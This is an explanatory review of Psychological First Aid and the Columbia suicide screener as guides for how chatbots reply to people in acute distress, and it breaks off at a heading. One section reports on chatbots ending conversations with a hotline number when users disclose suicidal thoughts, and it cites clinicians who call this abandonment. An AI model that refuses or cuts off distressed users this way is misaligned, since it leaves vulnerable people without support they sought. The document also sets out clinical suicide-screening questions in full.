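# Psychological First Aid and clinical crisis tools as models for how AI systems respond to people in acute distress

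## Why look to crisis care for guidance on chatbots?

Acute distress is overwhelming fear, grief, panic or despair in which a person needs help now, with or without suicidal thoughts. People in this state write to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the companies that make them have to decide how the chatbots will reply. Two tools from crisis care are relevant to that decision, though both are meant for one person helping another. Psychological First Aid (PFA) is brief, practical, non-intrusive support that a trained lay person gives someone soon after a crisis event, such as a flood, an assault or a sudden death in the family. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) is a set of direct questions about suicidal thoughts, intent, plans and behaviour.

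### How many people, and what they bring

The main source on how common suicidal conversations are is one company's analysis of its own traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) or intent. The message estimate uses broader criteria, since it includes hints and suicidal thoughts without any sign of a plan or intent, which the user estimate leaves out.

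ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that October, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). So 0.15% was roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new rate. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, an undated advertising announcement, puts them above 1 billion. At the old rate, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate still holds.

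The rate was already uncertain because it rests on conversations that an automated system flagged, and no clinician examined the people behind them. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has it, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and it warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods change. The count also misses anyone who is planning suicide but asks ChatGPT only for help with something unrelated, such as a cover letter.

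The count also does not cover every kind of acute distress. The same post estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. One person can fall into several of these groups, so the percentages cannot be added to get a total. The post gives no figure for panic or recent grief.

Surveys mostly ask about something milder than acute distress, and their results vary widely. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of them had told nobody. Dolan (2026) reports in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England said they used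 chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those students were also getting help from friends, family or services. Much of this sevenfold gap may be due to wording. A fifteen-year-old who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would count towards RAND's 19.2%, but might well not call it mental health support.

KFF's *1 in 5 Who Use AI for Health Cite Affordability and Access* (2026) reports that 16% of American adults had looked to AI for mental health information in the past year. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) gives the sample as 1,343 adults, interviewed in February and March. The percentage is higher among people who already use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help, as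 had almost half of users in severe psychological distress. The last figure matters most here because it suggests that the people in the worst state are the most likely to ask AI for help.

Pooling such results has not narrowed the range much. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists estimates from 5% of a group of US students in early 2024 to 49% of US adults with a past or present mental health condition, and cites a review with estimates for AI users ranging from 3% to 70%. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, gives 37% for British adults and 28% for an Australian community sample, but states that robust epidemiological data do not yet exist.

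There is almost no survey evidence on how people use chatbots for suicidal thoughts. As late as August 2026, *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) described the rate at which people intend to take such thoughts to a chatbot as unknown, and its own study had 58 participants. Researchers do know how common the thoughts are. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, the paper behind RAND's figure, cites a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of American high schoolers had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% reported an attempt. It also cites a 2025 poll in which 64% of those aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot. With both so common, some teenagers were bound to bring suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, whatever it was designed for.

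### What the words mean

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) uses "mental health crisis" only for acute, time-sensitive states of severe distress or raised risk that may need urgent support. Clinicians, by contrast, diagnose a disorder from a pattern of symptoms over time. Someone can have long-standing depression without being in crisis, or be in crisis without having a diagnosis. The study sorts crises into six categories: suicidal ideation, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, trouble with drugs or alcohol (including withdrawal), and dangerous risk-taking. Several of these can occur without any thought of suicide.

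Where suicidal thoughts are present, clinicians separate several states:

- **Passive ideation**: the person wishes to be dead, or not to wake up, but does not think of killing themselves.
- **Active ideation**: the person thinks of killing themselves.
- **Plan**: the person has worked out at least some of the particulars.
- **Intent**: the person means, to some degree, to act. Someone can have a detailed plan and little intent, or strong intent and hardly any plan.

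Beyond these lie preparation, such as writing a farewell letter, and the attempt itself.

Non-suicidal self-injury, deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, is hard to place in this scheme. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) put it at the near end of a spectrum that runs through suicidal ideation to attempt, and describe it as a way to relieve acute emotional pain. They also call it a distinct behaviour, which is true by definition. Treating self-injury and suicidality together is practical because they often occur in the same people, and past self-injury is, with past attempts, among the most reliable signs of later suicide risk. A chatbot usually has no access to that history, so it may be unable to tell from a single message about self-injury whether the person is suicidal.

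People also express suicidal thoughts indirectly. The interpersonal theory of suicide traces the desire for suicide to people feeling like a burden on others while also feeling that they don't belong anywhere. A person can describe both feelings at length without using the word "suicide", so a filter that searches for that word will miss them.

None of these states is fixed. Saltz and Leibowicz write that people move toward crisis and back toward stability, "sometimes within a single conversation". They cite no study, but the claim fits with crisis workers' efforts to calm callers before a call ends. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a request that looks ordinary on its own takes on a different meaning next to earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate conversation. This is evidence about what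 the system can detect, but only weak evidence about what the person feels, since someone who was suicidal from the first message may not say so until the thirtieth. Whether the person's state changed or they only revealed more hardly matters for the design of a reply, because a judgement that the software makes at the start and never revisits will be wrong for some users by the end.

### Who helps, with what training and under what duty

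The least specialised help comes from lay people. PFA providers may be aid workers, teachers or volunteers, and their training is short because the skills are practical. They learn how to approach someone, listen, help with immediate needs and link the person to others who can help. They hold no clinical licence and owe no clinician's duty of care, but they must do no harm, stay within their training and follow the rules of the organisation that sent them. Gatekeepers are also lay people, trained to notice suicide risk, ask about it and guide the person to help, often under a scheme called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"). One participant in the consultations behind Saltz and Leibowicz's primer asked whether chatbots might be the equivalent of gatekeepers rather than an emergency service. The comparison is modest but useful, although a chatbot cannot take the person to someone who can help,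 as a human gatekeeper usually can.

Structured screening gathers information but gives no comfort or treatment by itself. A nurse, doctor or trained school staff member asks a person fixed questions, most often from the C-SSRS, and records the answers. The C-SSRS gives different services a common vocabulary for severity, and the fixed wording keeps training brief. An institution that screens needs a rule for what happens after each "yes", and the person asking has to follow it.

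Crisis lines are telephone, text or chat services where people respond to those in crisis, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. The responders may be volunteers or paid staff, and many are not licensed clinicians. They train specifically for these conversations and work under supervision and a written protocol. Some protocols include active rescue, which means sending emergency services to a person at imminent risk, with or without their consent. Active rescue is the most contested part of a crisis line's work. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with lived experience that it can be fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary hospital stay.

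Clinicians (psychiatrists, psychologists and other licensed professionals) have years of study and supervised practice. They consider a person's history, circumstances and words together, and they can treat what they find. They are the only group in this list with a legally enforced professional duty of care, which can require them to break confidentiality when a patient is at imminent risk. They can also make a warm handover, in which they contact further help together with the person instead of just giving them a number.

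Among human helpers, then, responsibility grows roughly with training, but chatbots don't fit this pattern. Developers train them on vast amounts of text, including clinical writing, and chatbots receive expressions of suicidal thought on a scale that Saltz and Leibowicz call unmatched even by clinicians. Yet no chatbot holds a licence or has a supervisor listening in.

### The refusal and the hotline number

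For some years, chatbots commonly responded to messages about suicide by declining to continue and showing a crisis number. The practice probably came from search engines, which have displayed such numbers for more than a decade. McBain and colleagues call these replies "hard stops" in a 2025 paper quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz.

There is a sensible case for a fixed message that gives a crisis line number and ends the conversation. A model that has stopped talking cannot supply dangerous details or agree with someone that their life is hopeless. The number can help people who are willing to call it. A company can also test a fixed message once and know what every user will see, which it can't do with a free conversation.

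Clinicians' first objection is that confiding in a chatbot differs from using a search engine. People who search expect a page of links, but someone who confides in a chatbot is in the middle of a conversation that may have gone on for weeks, and it ends when they disclose their distress. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off at that point effectively abandons them and may itself be a harm. McBain and colleagues more mildly call it a possible missed opportunity.

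By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, because of cost, waiting lists, stigma or distrust. Some people who message a chatbot in distress already know about the crisis line and have decided not to call it, and giving them the number again doesn't address their reasons.

A hotline number also provides much less than a clinician would. A clinician would work with the person to write a safety plan, a short list of warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. How a referral is made also seems to affect whether it works. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handovers did significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. This evidence is only suggestive, because those patients already had a provider to introduce them and the comparison was not about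 suicidal crises. The case against the hard stop rests on good clinical reasoning and some evidence from related settings, rather than on a trial in which people who met one fared worse.

Hard stops also have a technical weakness because they depend on a trigger. A trigger based on explicit words will stop a bereaved parent or a student writing an essay, but miss someone who says only that everyone would be better off without them. Newer models that continue the conversation also have this problem. Arnaiz-Rodriguez found that all five models in the study handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly and relied on formulaic replies.

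Companies have since moved somewhat beyond simply referring people elsewhere. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* sets the aim that its model Claude respond with compassion while pointing people to helplines, professionals or trusted friends, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert to a person the user has chosen in advance. But once the conversation continues, someone has to decide whether the model should ask directly about suicide, how far it should agree with a despairing person, and when it should press them to call someone. Crisis workers have answers to all of these questions, but they devised them for a helper who can hear a voice shake, call back the next day and answer to a supervisor for a mistake. Some of the answers also have much better evidence behind them than others. The question is therefore which parts of human crisis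 practice should govern a chatbot's reply, and on what evidence.

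## What does Psychological First Aid tell a helper to do, and does it work?

Modern PFA is a reaction against psychological debriefing, an older method in which survivors described in detail what had just happened to them.

### From debriefing to first aid

*The Effectiveness and Implementation of Psychological First Aid as a Therapeutic Intervention* (Wang, Norman and colleagues, 2024) traces PFA to efforts to manage soldiers' distress in the Second World War. PFA developed slowly until the attacks of 11 September 2001 renewed interest in alternatives to debriefing.

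A typical debriefing session lasted about 90 minutes. *The Effectiveness of Debriefing on the Mental Health of Rescue Teams* lists its seven phases as introduction, facts, thoughts, reactions, symptoms, education and re-engagement. People went over the event, their thoughts and their feelings, and then learned about stress. The idea was that talking about all of this early would protect them.

Trials did not support debriefing. In one trial of 952 American peacekeepers, a single debriefing session made no significant difference overall to depression or to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. O'Neill, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress*, describe debriefing as ineffective or, in some cases, harmful, and warn that it risks making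 people process their emotions before they are ready. Sijbrandij, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Psychological First Aid Training on Knowledge and Understanding*, make the stronger claim that debriefing raised the risk of PTSD symptoms.

In 2009 a guideline group at the World Health Organization (WHO) looked at the evidence on both methods and concluded that helpers should offer PFA rather than debriefing to people in severe distress after a recent trauma. In 2011 WHO published *Psychological first aid*, a guide for field workers that 23 international agencies endorsed.

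Most versions of PFA build on five elements that the psychologist Stevan Hobfoll and 19 other experts agreed on at a conference in 2004: a sense of safety, calm, efficacy (the feeling that one can cope, alone or as a community), connectedness to other people, and hope. Figueroa, Cortés and colleagues (2022) note in *The ABCDE psychological first aid intervention decreases early PTSD symptoms* that PFA does not encourage early venting, because it could make stress reactions worse. Hope seems to be the hardest of the five elements to turn into an instruction. When Wang and colleagues compared PFA protocols, most had concrete techniques for the other four but offered much less for hope.

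### The WHO guide, step by step

WHO organises the work around three verbs, look, listen and link, with some preparation beforehand and a proper goodbye at the end.

To **prepare**, the helper finds out what happened, how many people it affected and whether the danger is over. The helper also finds out who is providing food, shelter, medical care and help tracing relatives, because without this knowledge the helper can offer little beyond sympathy. WHO recommends working through an organisation or community group. People who turn up on their own may get hurt and are unlikely to be able to connect anyone with services.

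To **look**, the helper scans the scene, if only for a few moments, for danger, people with urgent physical needs, and people in serious distress. A helper who isn't sure the place is safe stays out, tries to get help and, if possible, talks to people from a distance. People in serious distress may be loud, but they may also sit motionless, not respond, or be unable to give their own name.

To **listen**, the helper approaches the person, gives their own name and organisation, and asks whether the person would like help. The helper finds somewhere quiet if possible, then asks what the person needs, even when it looks obvious, and what matters most at that moment. The helper listens if the person wants to tell their story, and can otherwise stay nearby without talking.

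In one of the guide's sample conversations, a woman stands crying outside a building that has just collapsed in an earthquake, and wonders whether to go back in for her colleagues. The helper tells her it isn't safe, takes her a short distance away and offers her water. They sit in silence for two or three minutes until she says she feels terrible for having run. The helper says this is understandable, but adds that running was a good instinct and that she might otherwise have been injured. This validates her guilt as a natural feeling without agreeing that she did wrong. By the end of the conversation, they are working out how to phone her family.

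Some people are too agitated, or too detached, for a conversation. For them the guide has a short set of calming techniques. The helper speaks softly, keeps some eye contact where the culture allows it, and reminds the person that they are safe, but only if that is true. Someone who feels unreal or cut off from their surroundings may benefit from grounding, which means directing attention to the body and to the immediate environment. The helper asks them to:

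- put their feet on the floor and feel them there;
- tap their fingers or hands on their lap;
- notice things around them that aren't distressing, and say what they can see and hear;
- pay attention to their breathing, and breathe slowly.

To **link**, the helper connects the person with practical help, information and other people, for example by explaining how to register for food aid or lending a phone. WHO calls this a major part of PFA. A person with ten problems may need help deciding which to deal with today, since managing even a few gives back some sense of control. The helper also asks how the person has coped with hard times before, and encourages habits that tend to help, such as rest, regular meals and talking to friends, over drinking, sleeping all day or avoiding everyone. When giving information, the helper should say where it comes from and how reliable it is.

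This part of the guide tells helpers to respect a person's religious beliefs and to encourage prayer if the person finds it helpful. Helpers should neither agree with nor reject a religious interpretation of the disaster, even if the person asks them to. If a survivor wonders whether a flood was a punishment, for example, the helper should listen respectfully without saying whether it was.

To **end** the contact, the helper explains that they are leaving and, if someone else is taking over, tries to introduce them. This introduction is effectively a warm handover, though the guidance doesn't use that term. The person being helped should know what to expect from any service they have agreed to contact, and have the details they need to follow up. A helper who has promised to check back must do so.

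### What to say and what to avoid

The guide's advice on wording is more specific than its general principles. Among the things WHO recommends are:

- acknowledging feelings and losses, for example with "I'm so sorry. I can imagine this is very sad for you";
- admitting ignorance and offering to find out;
- giving facts in simple words;
- pointing out what the person has already done to help themselves;
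- showing that one is listening, if only with a nod, and leaving room for silence.

The things to avoid include:

- telling people how to feel, as in "You shouldn't feel that way" or "You should feel lucky you survived";
- pressing for the story, interrupting it or glancing at a watch;
- talking about one's own troubles, or about what happened to somebody else;
- making promises or giving reassurance with nothing behind it;
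- using technical terms, or words such as "crazy";
- acting as though one has to solve all of the person's problems.

Most of these mistakes come from kindness. It is natural to tell a crying stranger that everything will be fine, or that you went through the same thing last year. The guide advises against false reassurance partly for ethical reasons, since it also tells helpers to be honest and trustworthy. There is also a practical reason, because a mother who is told that her son is surely safe may stop looking for him.

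### The American field guide

The main American version is the *Psychological First Aid Field Operations Guide*, from the National Child Traumatic Stress Network and the National Center for PTSD. Its second edition appeared in 2006, five years before WHO's guide. It divides the work into eight core actions:

1. Contact and engagement.
2. Safety and comfort.
3. Stabilisation, if the person needs it.
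4. Gathering information about current needs and concerns.
5. Practical assistance.
6. Connection with social supports.
7. Information on coping.
8. Linkage with other services.

The two guides recommend much the same behaviour. The American guide's contact, comfort, stabilisation and information gathering fall mostly under WHO's "listen", and its last four actions under "link". They differ in emphasis. The WHO guide gives more space to the scene, with separate steps for preparing and looking, which makes sense for a volunteer about to enter a damaged town. The American guide makes stabilisation a separate action, while WHO's has a box of calming techniques. The American guide also lists practical help, social support, coping advice and referral separately, so a trainer can more easily check whether a helper left one out.

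Researchers have adapted the American version freely. In the trials Wang and colleagues reviewed, one team prioritised engagement and stabilisation, while another used only some of the components and taught them in groups. Two trials of the American version may therefore have tested rather different interventions.

### Who PFA is for

WHO intends PFA for people who have very recently been through a serious crisis event. Helpers usually give it during the event or immediately afterwards, though sometimes days or weeks later, and often in a single meeting. It isn't professional counselling, and helpers don't ask anyone to analyse what happened. Some people won't want it, and WHO says helpers shouldn't force it on them.

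According to the guide, people need more than PFA immediately if they have life-threatening injuries, are too upset to care for themselves or their children, or may hurt themselves or others. The helper's job with a suicidal person is to stay, keep them as safe as possible and get someone better qualified. The guide doesn't include a set of questions for finding out whether someone is suicidal, or instructions for talking with them about it. Wang and colleagues mention some later protocols that explain how to make a safety plan for suicide prevention.

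The requirement of a recent event also excludes many people in acute distress. A man who has just watched his house burn down meets it, but a student who has felt worthless since the spring and writes to a chatbot may not. Listening quietly and avoiding false reassurance would still probably do the student no harm.

### What the trials found

When WHO recommended PFA in 2009, nobody had tested it properly. A review that WHO commissioned that year screened 516 references and found no studies of PFA's effects. A second review, supported by the American Red Cross and published in 2012, screened 275 references and also found none.

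The Belgian Red Cross then ran its own search, because it wanted an evidence-based course for its volunteers. *A Systematic Literature Search on Psychological First Aid* (Dieltjens, Moonens and colleagues, 2014) used much broader search terms and screened 10,097 records. It was the third search in five years to find no study that reviewers could use, and the team concluded that it was impossible to write evidence-based guidelines on which practices help most. Their criteria were strict, and excluded one-to-one sessions, which is how many helpers give PFA. Wang and colleagues later counted a trial from 2012, within the period the Belgian search covered, so the Belgian team must have either missed it or ruled it out.

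The evidence has improved only slightly since then. Wang and colleagues found eight trials that randomly assigned people to PFA or to something else.

| Participants | Comparison | Result for PFA |
|---|---|---|
| 221 emergency department patients and companions, Chile | Information about reactions to trauma | More relief straight afterwards and fewer PTSD symptoms at one month; no difference in PTSD diagnoses |
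| 172 crime victims, US | Usual services | No advantage on psychiatric symptoms; better general functioning |
| 105 residents of a high-crime community, US | EMDR (a trauma therapy using eye movements) or stress management | All three groups improved, the EMDR group fastest |
| 314 injured children, US | Education about trauma | Similar change in symptoms; some gains in behaviour |
| 126 soldiers back from deployment, US | Assessment only | No advantage |
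| 99 young children facing deportation, Israel | Drawing | Less anxiety and depression |
| 119 students who had watched a violent film, US | Group discussion | Less anxiety straight afterwards and half an hour later |
| 42 students who had discussed a stressful event, US | Social acknowledgement | Less anxiety half an hour later |

None of the eight trials tested the look, listen and link protocol as WHO wrote it. The interventions ranged from a half-hour session with a group of six-year-olds to four two-hour meetings with soldiers over ten months. Wang and colleagues judged the trials too different to pool and rated all eight at moderate or high risk of bias.

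The evidence for PFA is strongest for short-term calming. Six of the trials measured anxiety or something close to it, and PFA did better than the comparison in four. But two of those four took place in a laboratory with college students who had watched an upsetting five-minute film, which is very different from having just lost a brother. The Chilean trial used a single question about how people felt after the session.

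The results for lasting illness are weaker. Of the five trials that measured PTSD symptoms, only the Chilean one found PFA better than its comparison. In the high-crime community, PTSD symptoms fell by nearly a full standard deviation in the month after PFA. But symptoms also fell in the other two groups, and every group received some help, so the trial can't separate the effect of PFA from natural recovery. The PFA in that trial also consisted of four sessions of 90 minutes or more with specialists, which is closer to a short course of therapy than to first aid. On depression, five of six trials found no advantage for PFA, and the exception was the one with young children in Israel.

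The trial with crime victims is probably the most realistic of the American ones. The victims received two or three sessions, up to three weeks after the crime, and over the next four months their psychiatric symptoms were no better than those of people who got the usual services. Wang and colleagues count the trial's result for general functioning as positive. Figueroa and colleagues say that result came from a post hoc analysis, one the researchers chose after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight.

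Wang and colleagues also included six studies that had no comparison group. In most of them, people were less distressed, or coping better, some time after PFA than before it. This is weak evidence that PFA works because, according to WHO's own guide, most people recover from a crisis anyway.

### A closer look at the Chilean trial

Wang and colleagues call the Chilean trial the most robust of the eight. It is also fairly close to what WHO had in mind, since someone who wasn't a clinician gave a single session soon after the event. Their table reports two benefits of PFA, but with p-values of .38 and .33. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect, and researchers usually want it below .05. The trial's own paper gives .038 and .033, so the table seems to be missing a zero in each.

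In the trial, Figueroa and colleagues gave ten psychology undergraduates eight hours of PFA training. Nurses in five emergency departments in Santiago alerted the students to people in visible distress after a life-threatening event in the previous 72 hours, most often a sudden illness. Half of the 221 participants got a 30- to 60-minute session that included listening, a breathing exercise, help sorting out their most urgent needs, referral to services and relatives, and information about normal reactions to trauma. The other half got only the information, which took five to ten minutes.

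Straight after the session, participants rated how they felt from 0 (much worse) to 10 (much better). Both groups felt a lot better, averaging 9.06 with PFA and 8.55 with information alone, a difference of half a point. The PFA group also got far more of someone's time, so the trial can't show whether the particular steps mattered or whether an hour of friendly company would have done as well. A defender of PFA might reply that friendly company is a large part of the method.

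A month later, 23 of 76 people in the PFA group (30.3%) had PTSD, compared with 18 of 75 in the information group (24.0%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from odds of PTSD about a third lower with PFA to odds three times higher, so the trial could not rule out either a useful benefit or some harm. The sample size was chosen to detect a halving of PTSD, and the results showed no sign of one.

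The finding of fewer PTSD symptoms at one month is less reliable than its p-value suggests. It comes from the 65 of 221 participants who came back for an interview, as many people were away on their summer holidays. On a scale from 17 to 85, the average score was 36.26 with PFA and 43.62 without. The p-value for that difference is .092 in a simple comparison, .033 after adjusting for how depressed people were at the start, and .044 after the researchers estimated the missing scores. The adjustment is reasonable because early depression predicted later symptoms, but a solid result wouldn't depend on it. The trial also had four secondary outcomes, and neither of the two significant ones would remain significant after a standard correction for testing that many. At six months there was no difference, though the researchers could reach only 91 people by then.

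Two of the trial's researchers disclose that they earn fees from teaching this version of PFA, but they state that it does not prevent PTSD and warn against unrealistic expectations.

Researchers in Chile have since published a repeat of the trial, with 166 people in two emergency departments. After three months, PFA had no significant advantage over information alone for either PTSD symptoms (p = .148) or depression (p = .201). The comparison was limited because more than half of the participants had dropped out by then, and 30% of the information group had also received active listening, which helpers were free to provide to anyone who asked. Participants who received more of the PFA steps had larger drops in PTSD symptoms, but the number of steps wasn't randomly assigned. Fewer people in the PFA group reported drinking more, using more drugs or having new conflicts with others since the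 trauma. These results are worth following up, but with about 80 people left in the trial and several such outcomes, they are only weak evidence.

The trials provide some evidence that PFA makes people feel better within the hour, but almost none that it prevents PTSD or depression. In its 2019 guidelines, the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies listed four early treatments with emerging evidence for preventing PTSD symptoms in adults, and PFA was not one of them.

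### Why agencies recommend it anyway

One reason is that in 2009 WHO was choosing between PFA, which had not been tested in trials, and debriefing, which had been tested with discouraging results. Relief workers were going to talk to survivors either way, and the method that didn't push people to relive the event was the safer choice.

Much of PFA doesn't need a trial. Helpers can justify looking for a lost child's parents or giving water to someone who has none, whatever the effect on PTSD scores. Figueroa and colleagues quote an earlier description of PFA as "documenting and operationalizing good common sense". PFA's psychological claims do need testing, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Hobfoll's group drew its five elements from research in related fields and did not search the literature systematically. Dieltjens and colleagues gave the group's guidelines 20% for rigour of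 development, the lowest score of the five sets they assessed.

Good trials are also hard to run. Disasters come without warning, and researchers worry about disrupting relief work. PFA varies from place to place, so results from one version may not apply to another. Dieltjens and colleagues add that some professionals resist evidence-based practice. These difficulties are reasons to be patient with the evidence, but they don't explain why the two trials in ordinary hospitals, rather than disaster zones, found so little lasting benefit.

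PFA is also quick to teach. The facilitator's manual for WHO's *Psychological first aid* sets out a half-day orientation. In Sierra Leone, after the Ebola epidemic, Sijbrandij and colleagues randomly assigned 129 small health centres to a one-day course or a waiting list. Staff who took the course knew more about how to support distressed people, by about half a standard deviation shortly afterwards and slightly less at six months. By six months they were also better at describing what they would do for two imaginary patients. They were no more confident, though, and the trial did not measure how their real patients fared. *Psychological First Aid in Schools to prepare staff*, the protocol for a newer trial in 18 Australian schools, also focuses on staff. Its main outcome is how prepared they are, although the researchers will survey students too.

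People who have given or received PFA mostly like it. In the interviews that Wang and colleagues reviewed, British health workers who had support from colleagues during the COVID-19 pandemic valued active listening most. Helpers were less comfortable. Some in West Africa had only a vague idea of what PFA was, and others worried that they would encourage people to share memories and then not know how to handle them. Every version in the review was face to face, so none of this evidence comes from written conversations with a human or a chatbot.

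The trials provide even less evidence on suicide. Both Chilean trials excluded people who had just attempted suicide, and Wang and colleagues list no trial that measured suicidal thoughts or attempts. WHO tells helpers to get more advanced help for people who may hurt themselves, but helpers must first identify them, and many people won't mention suicide unless asked.

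## How does the Columbia suicide screen work?

The C-SSRS has the questions about suicide that the WHO guide lacks. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, researchers at Columbia University, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Pittsburgh developed the scale for a 2007 study of treatments to reduce suicide risk in teenagers with depression. The Lighthouse Project distributes the scale and trains people to use it.

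Before the C-SSRS, different services used different words for the same behaviour, so nobody could reliably compare suicide attempts between hospitals or work out whether a new drug was making patients suicidal. In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the C-SSRS its preferred measure for drug trials.

The full scale is an interview in which the interviewer rates how severe the person's suicidal thoughts are, from a wish to be dead up to a plan with intent. The interviewer also asks how often the thoughts come, how long they last, how well the person can control them, what stops the person from acting on them and why the person has them. The interviewer records any non-suicidal self-injury and any suicidal behaviour, including attempts that the person abandoned or someone else interrupted, and rates how much physical harm an attempt did or could have done.

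The screener is much shorter, with the five levels of severity and a single question about behaviour. It takes a few minutes at most, and the Columbia Lighthouse Project says that people need no mental health training to use it.

### The six questions

A primary care version of the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* screener defines each item. Questions 1 to 5 cover the past month.

1. Wish to be dead. The questioner asks whether the person has wished to be dead, or to fall asleep and never wake up. A yes to this question alone means passive ideation.
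2. Thoughts of killing oneself. "Have you had any actual thoughts of killing yourself?" A yes means active ideation, however vague.
3. Thoughts of how. "Have you been thinking about how you might do this?" The person has a method in mind but hasn't worked out a time or place.
4. Intent. "Have you had these thoughts and had some intention of acting on them?" People who have the thoughts but are sure they won't act on them count as a no.
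5. Plan with intent. The questioner asks whether the person has started to work out the details, and then whether they intend to go through with it.
6. Behaviour. The questioner asks whether the person has ever done, started or prepared anything to end their life and, if so, whether it was in the past three months. Writing a farewell letter counts, so someone who has never made an attempt can still answer yes. Non-suicidal self-injury doesn't count.

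Everyone gets questions 1 and 2. If the answer to question 2 is yes, the questioner asks questions 3 through 6. If it is no, they skip to question 6, since it makes little sense to ask how someone might act on thoughts they say they don't have. Question 6 still matters because someone with no suicidal thoughts this month may have made an attempt six weeks ago.

Maya, an invented patient at a clinic, has lost her job and says she often wishes she could go to sleep and not wake up. She hasn't thought of killing herself, so the nurse skips to question 6, and Maya says she has never done anything to end her life. She has answered three questions and said yes to one.

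Daniel also wishes he were dead, but he says yes to question 2, so the nurse asks him all the remaining questions. He has thought about how he might do it and has some intention of acting, but no detailed plan. Last week he wrote a letter for his children to find after his death. He has answered yes to questions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the behaviour was recent.

### What happens after a yes

The clinic decides how to respond to either set of answers, because the Columbia Lighthouse Project lets each organisation set its own thresholds. The project offers examples from hospitals, prisons, military services and others. An outpatient form, also headed *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, has the same six questions as the primary care form but a different set of responses, labelled only as "possible".

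| Answer | Primary care form | Outpatient form |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to 1 or 2 | Referral to mental health services | Referral |
| Yes to 3 (thoughts of how) | Consultation with a psychiatric nurse or social worker; consider safety precautions | Referral |
| Yes to 4 (intent) or 5 (plan with intent) | Consultation and safety precautions | Consultation and safety precautions |
| Yes to 6, more than three months ago | Consultation; consider safety precautions | Referral |
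| Yes to 6, within three months | Consultation and safety precautions | Consultation and safety precautions |

Under both forms, Maya gets a referral, and Daniel gets a consultation and safety precautions, which usually mean that staff don't leave him alone. If Daniel had thought about how he might kill himself but had no intention of acting and had written no letter, the primary care clinic would have him talk to a psychiatric nurse or social worker, while the outpatient clinic would only refer him, and neither form includes a reason for the response it lists.

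The primary care form also bases the response on the last question answered yes, which isn't always the most serious one. Someone who has a plan and intends to carry it out should get safety precautions. But if that person also made an attempt ten years ago, their last yes is to question 6, and the form's instruction is then only to consider precautions. Software that followed the form exactly would apply that weaker instruction, though a sensible nurse would choose the stricter one.

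Whatever thresholds an organisation uses, it needs enough staff to act on the answers. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (Scudder, Rosin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about a fifth of young emergency patients screened positive when hospitals screened everyone. In a study of more than 12,000 patients, 19% screened positive on the C-SSRS. At that rate, a department that screens 50 teenagers a day has nine or ten to follow up each day.

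### Why the wording is so direct

Gentler wording is ambiguous. A teenager who self-injures without wanting to die could truthfully say yes to a question about "hurting yourself". Someone who sees suicide as a reasonable way out could truthfully say they aren't planning "anything silly". The Columbia Lighthouse Project says plain language gets the most honest and clear answers, but it offers no comparison of different wordings.

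People also tend not to bring up suicidal thoughts themselves. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* describes software that read what people wrote about themselves and judged how much support they needed. The simpler version was especially likely to miss suicidality, and it improved significantly when people also answered an explicit question about suicide. Some of that improvement came from the study's design, because the therapists who supplied the reference ratings judged each person's suicidality immediately before judging their need for support. The result still suggests that a system that only reads what people volunteer will miss some of those at risk.

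Direct questions also miss some people. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* points out that some patients are ambivalent about disclosing suicidal thoughts, and that some who have decided to attempt suicide do all they can to hide it.

### Does asking put the idea in someone's head?

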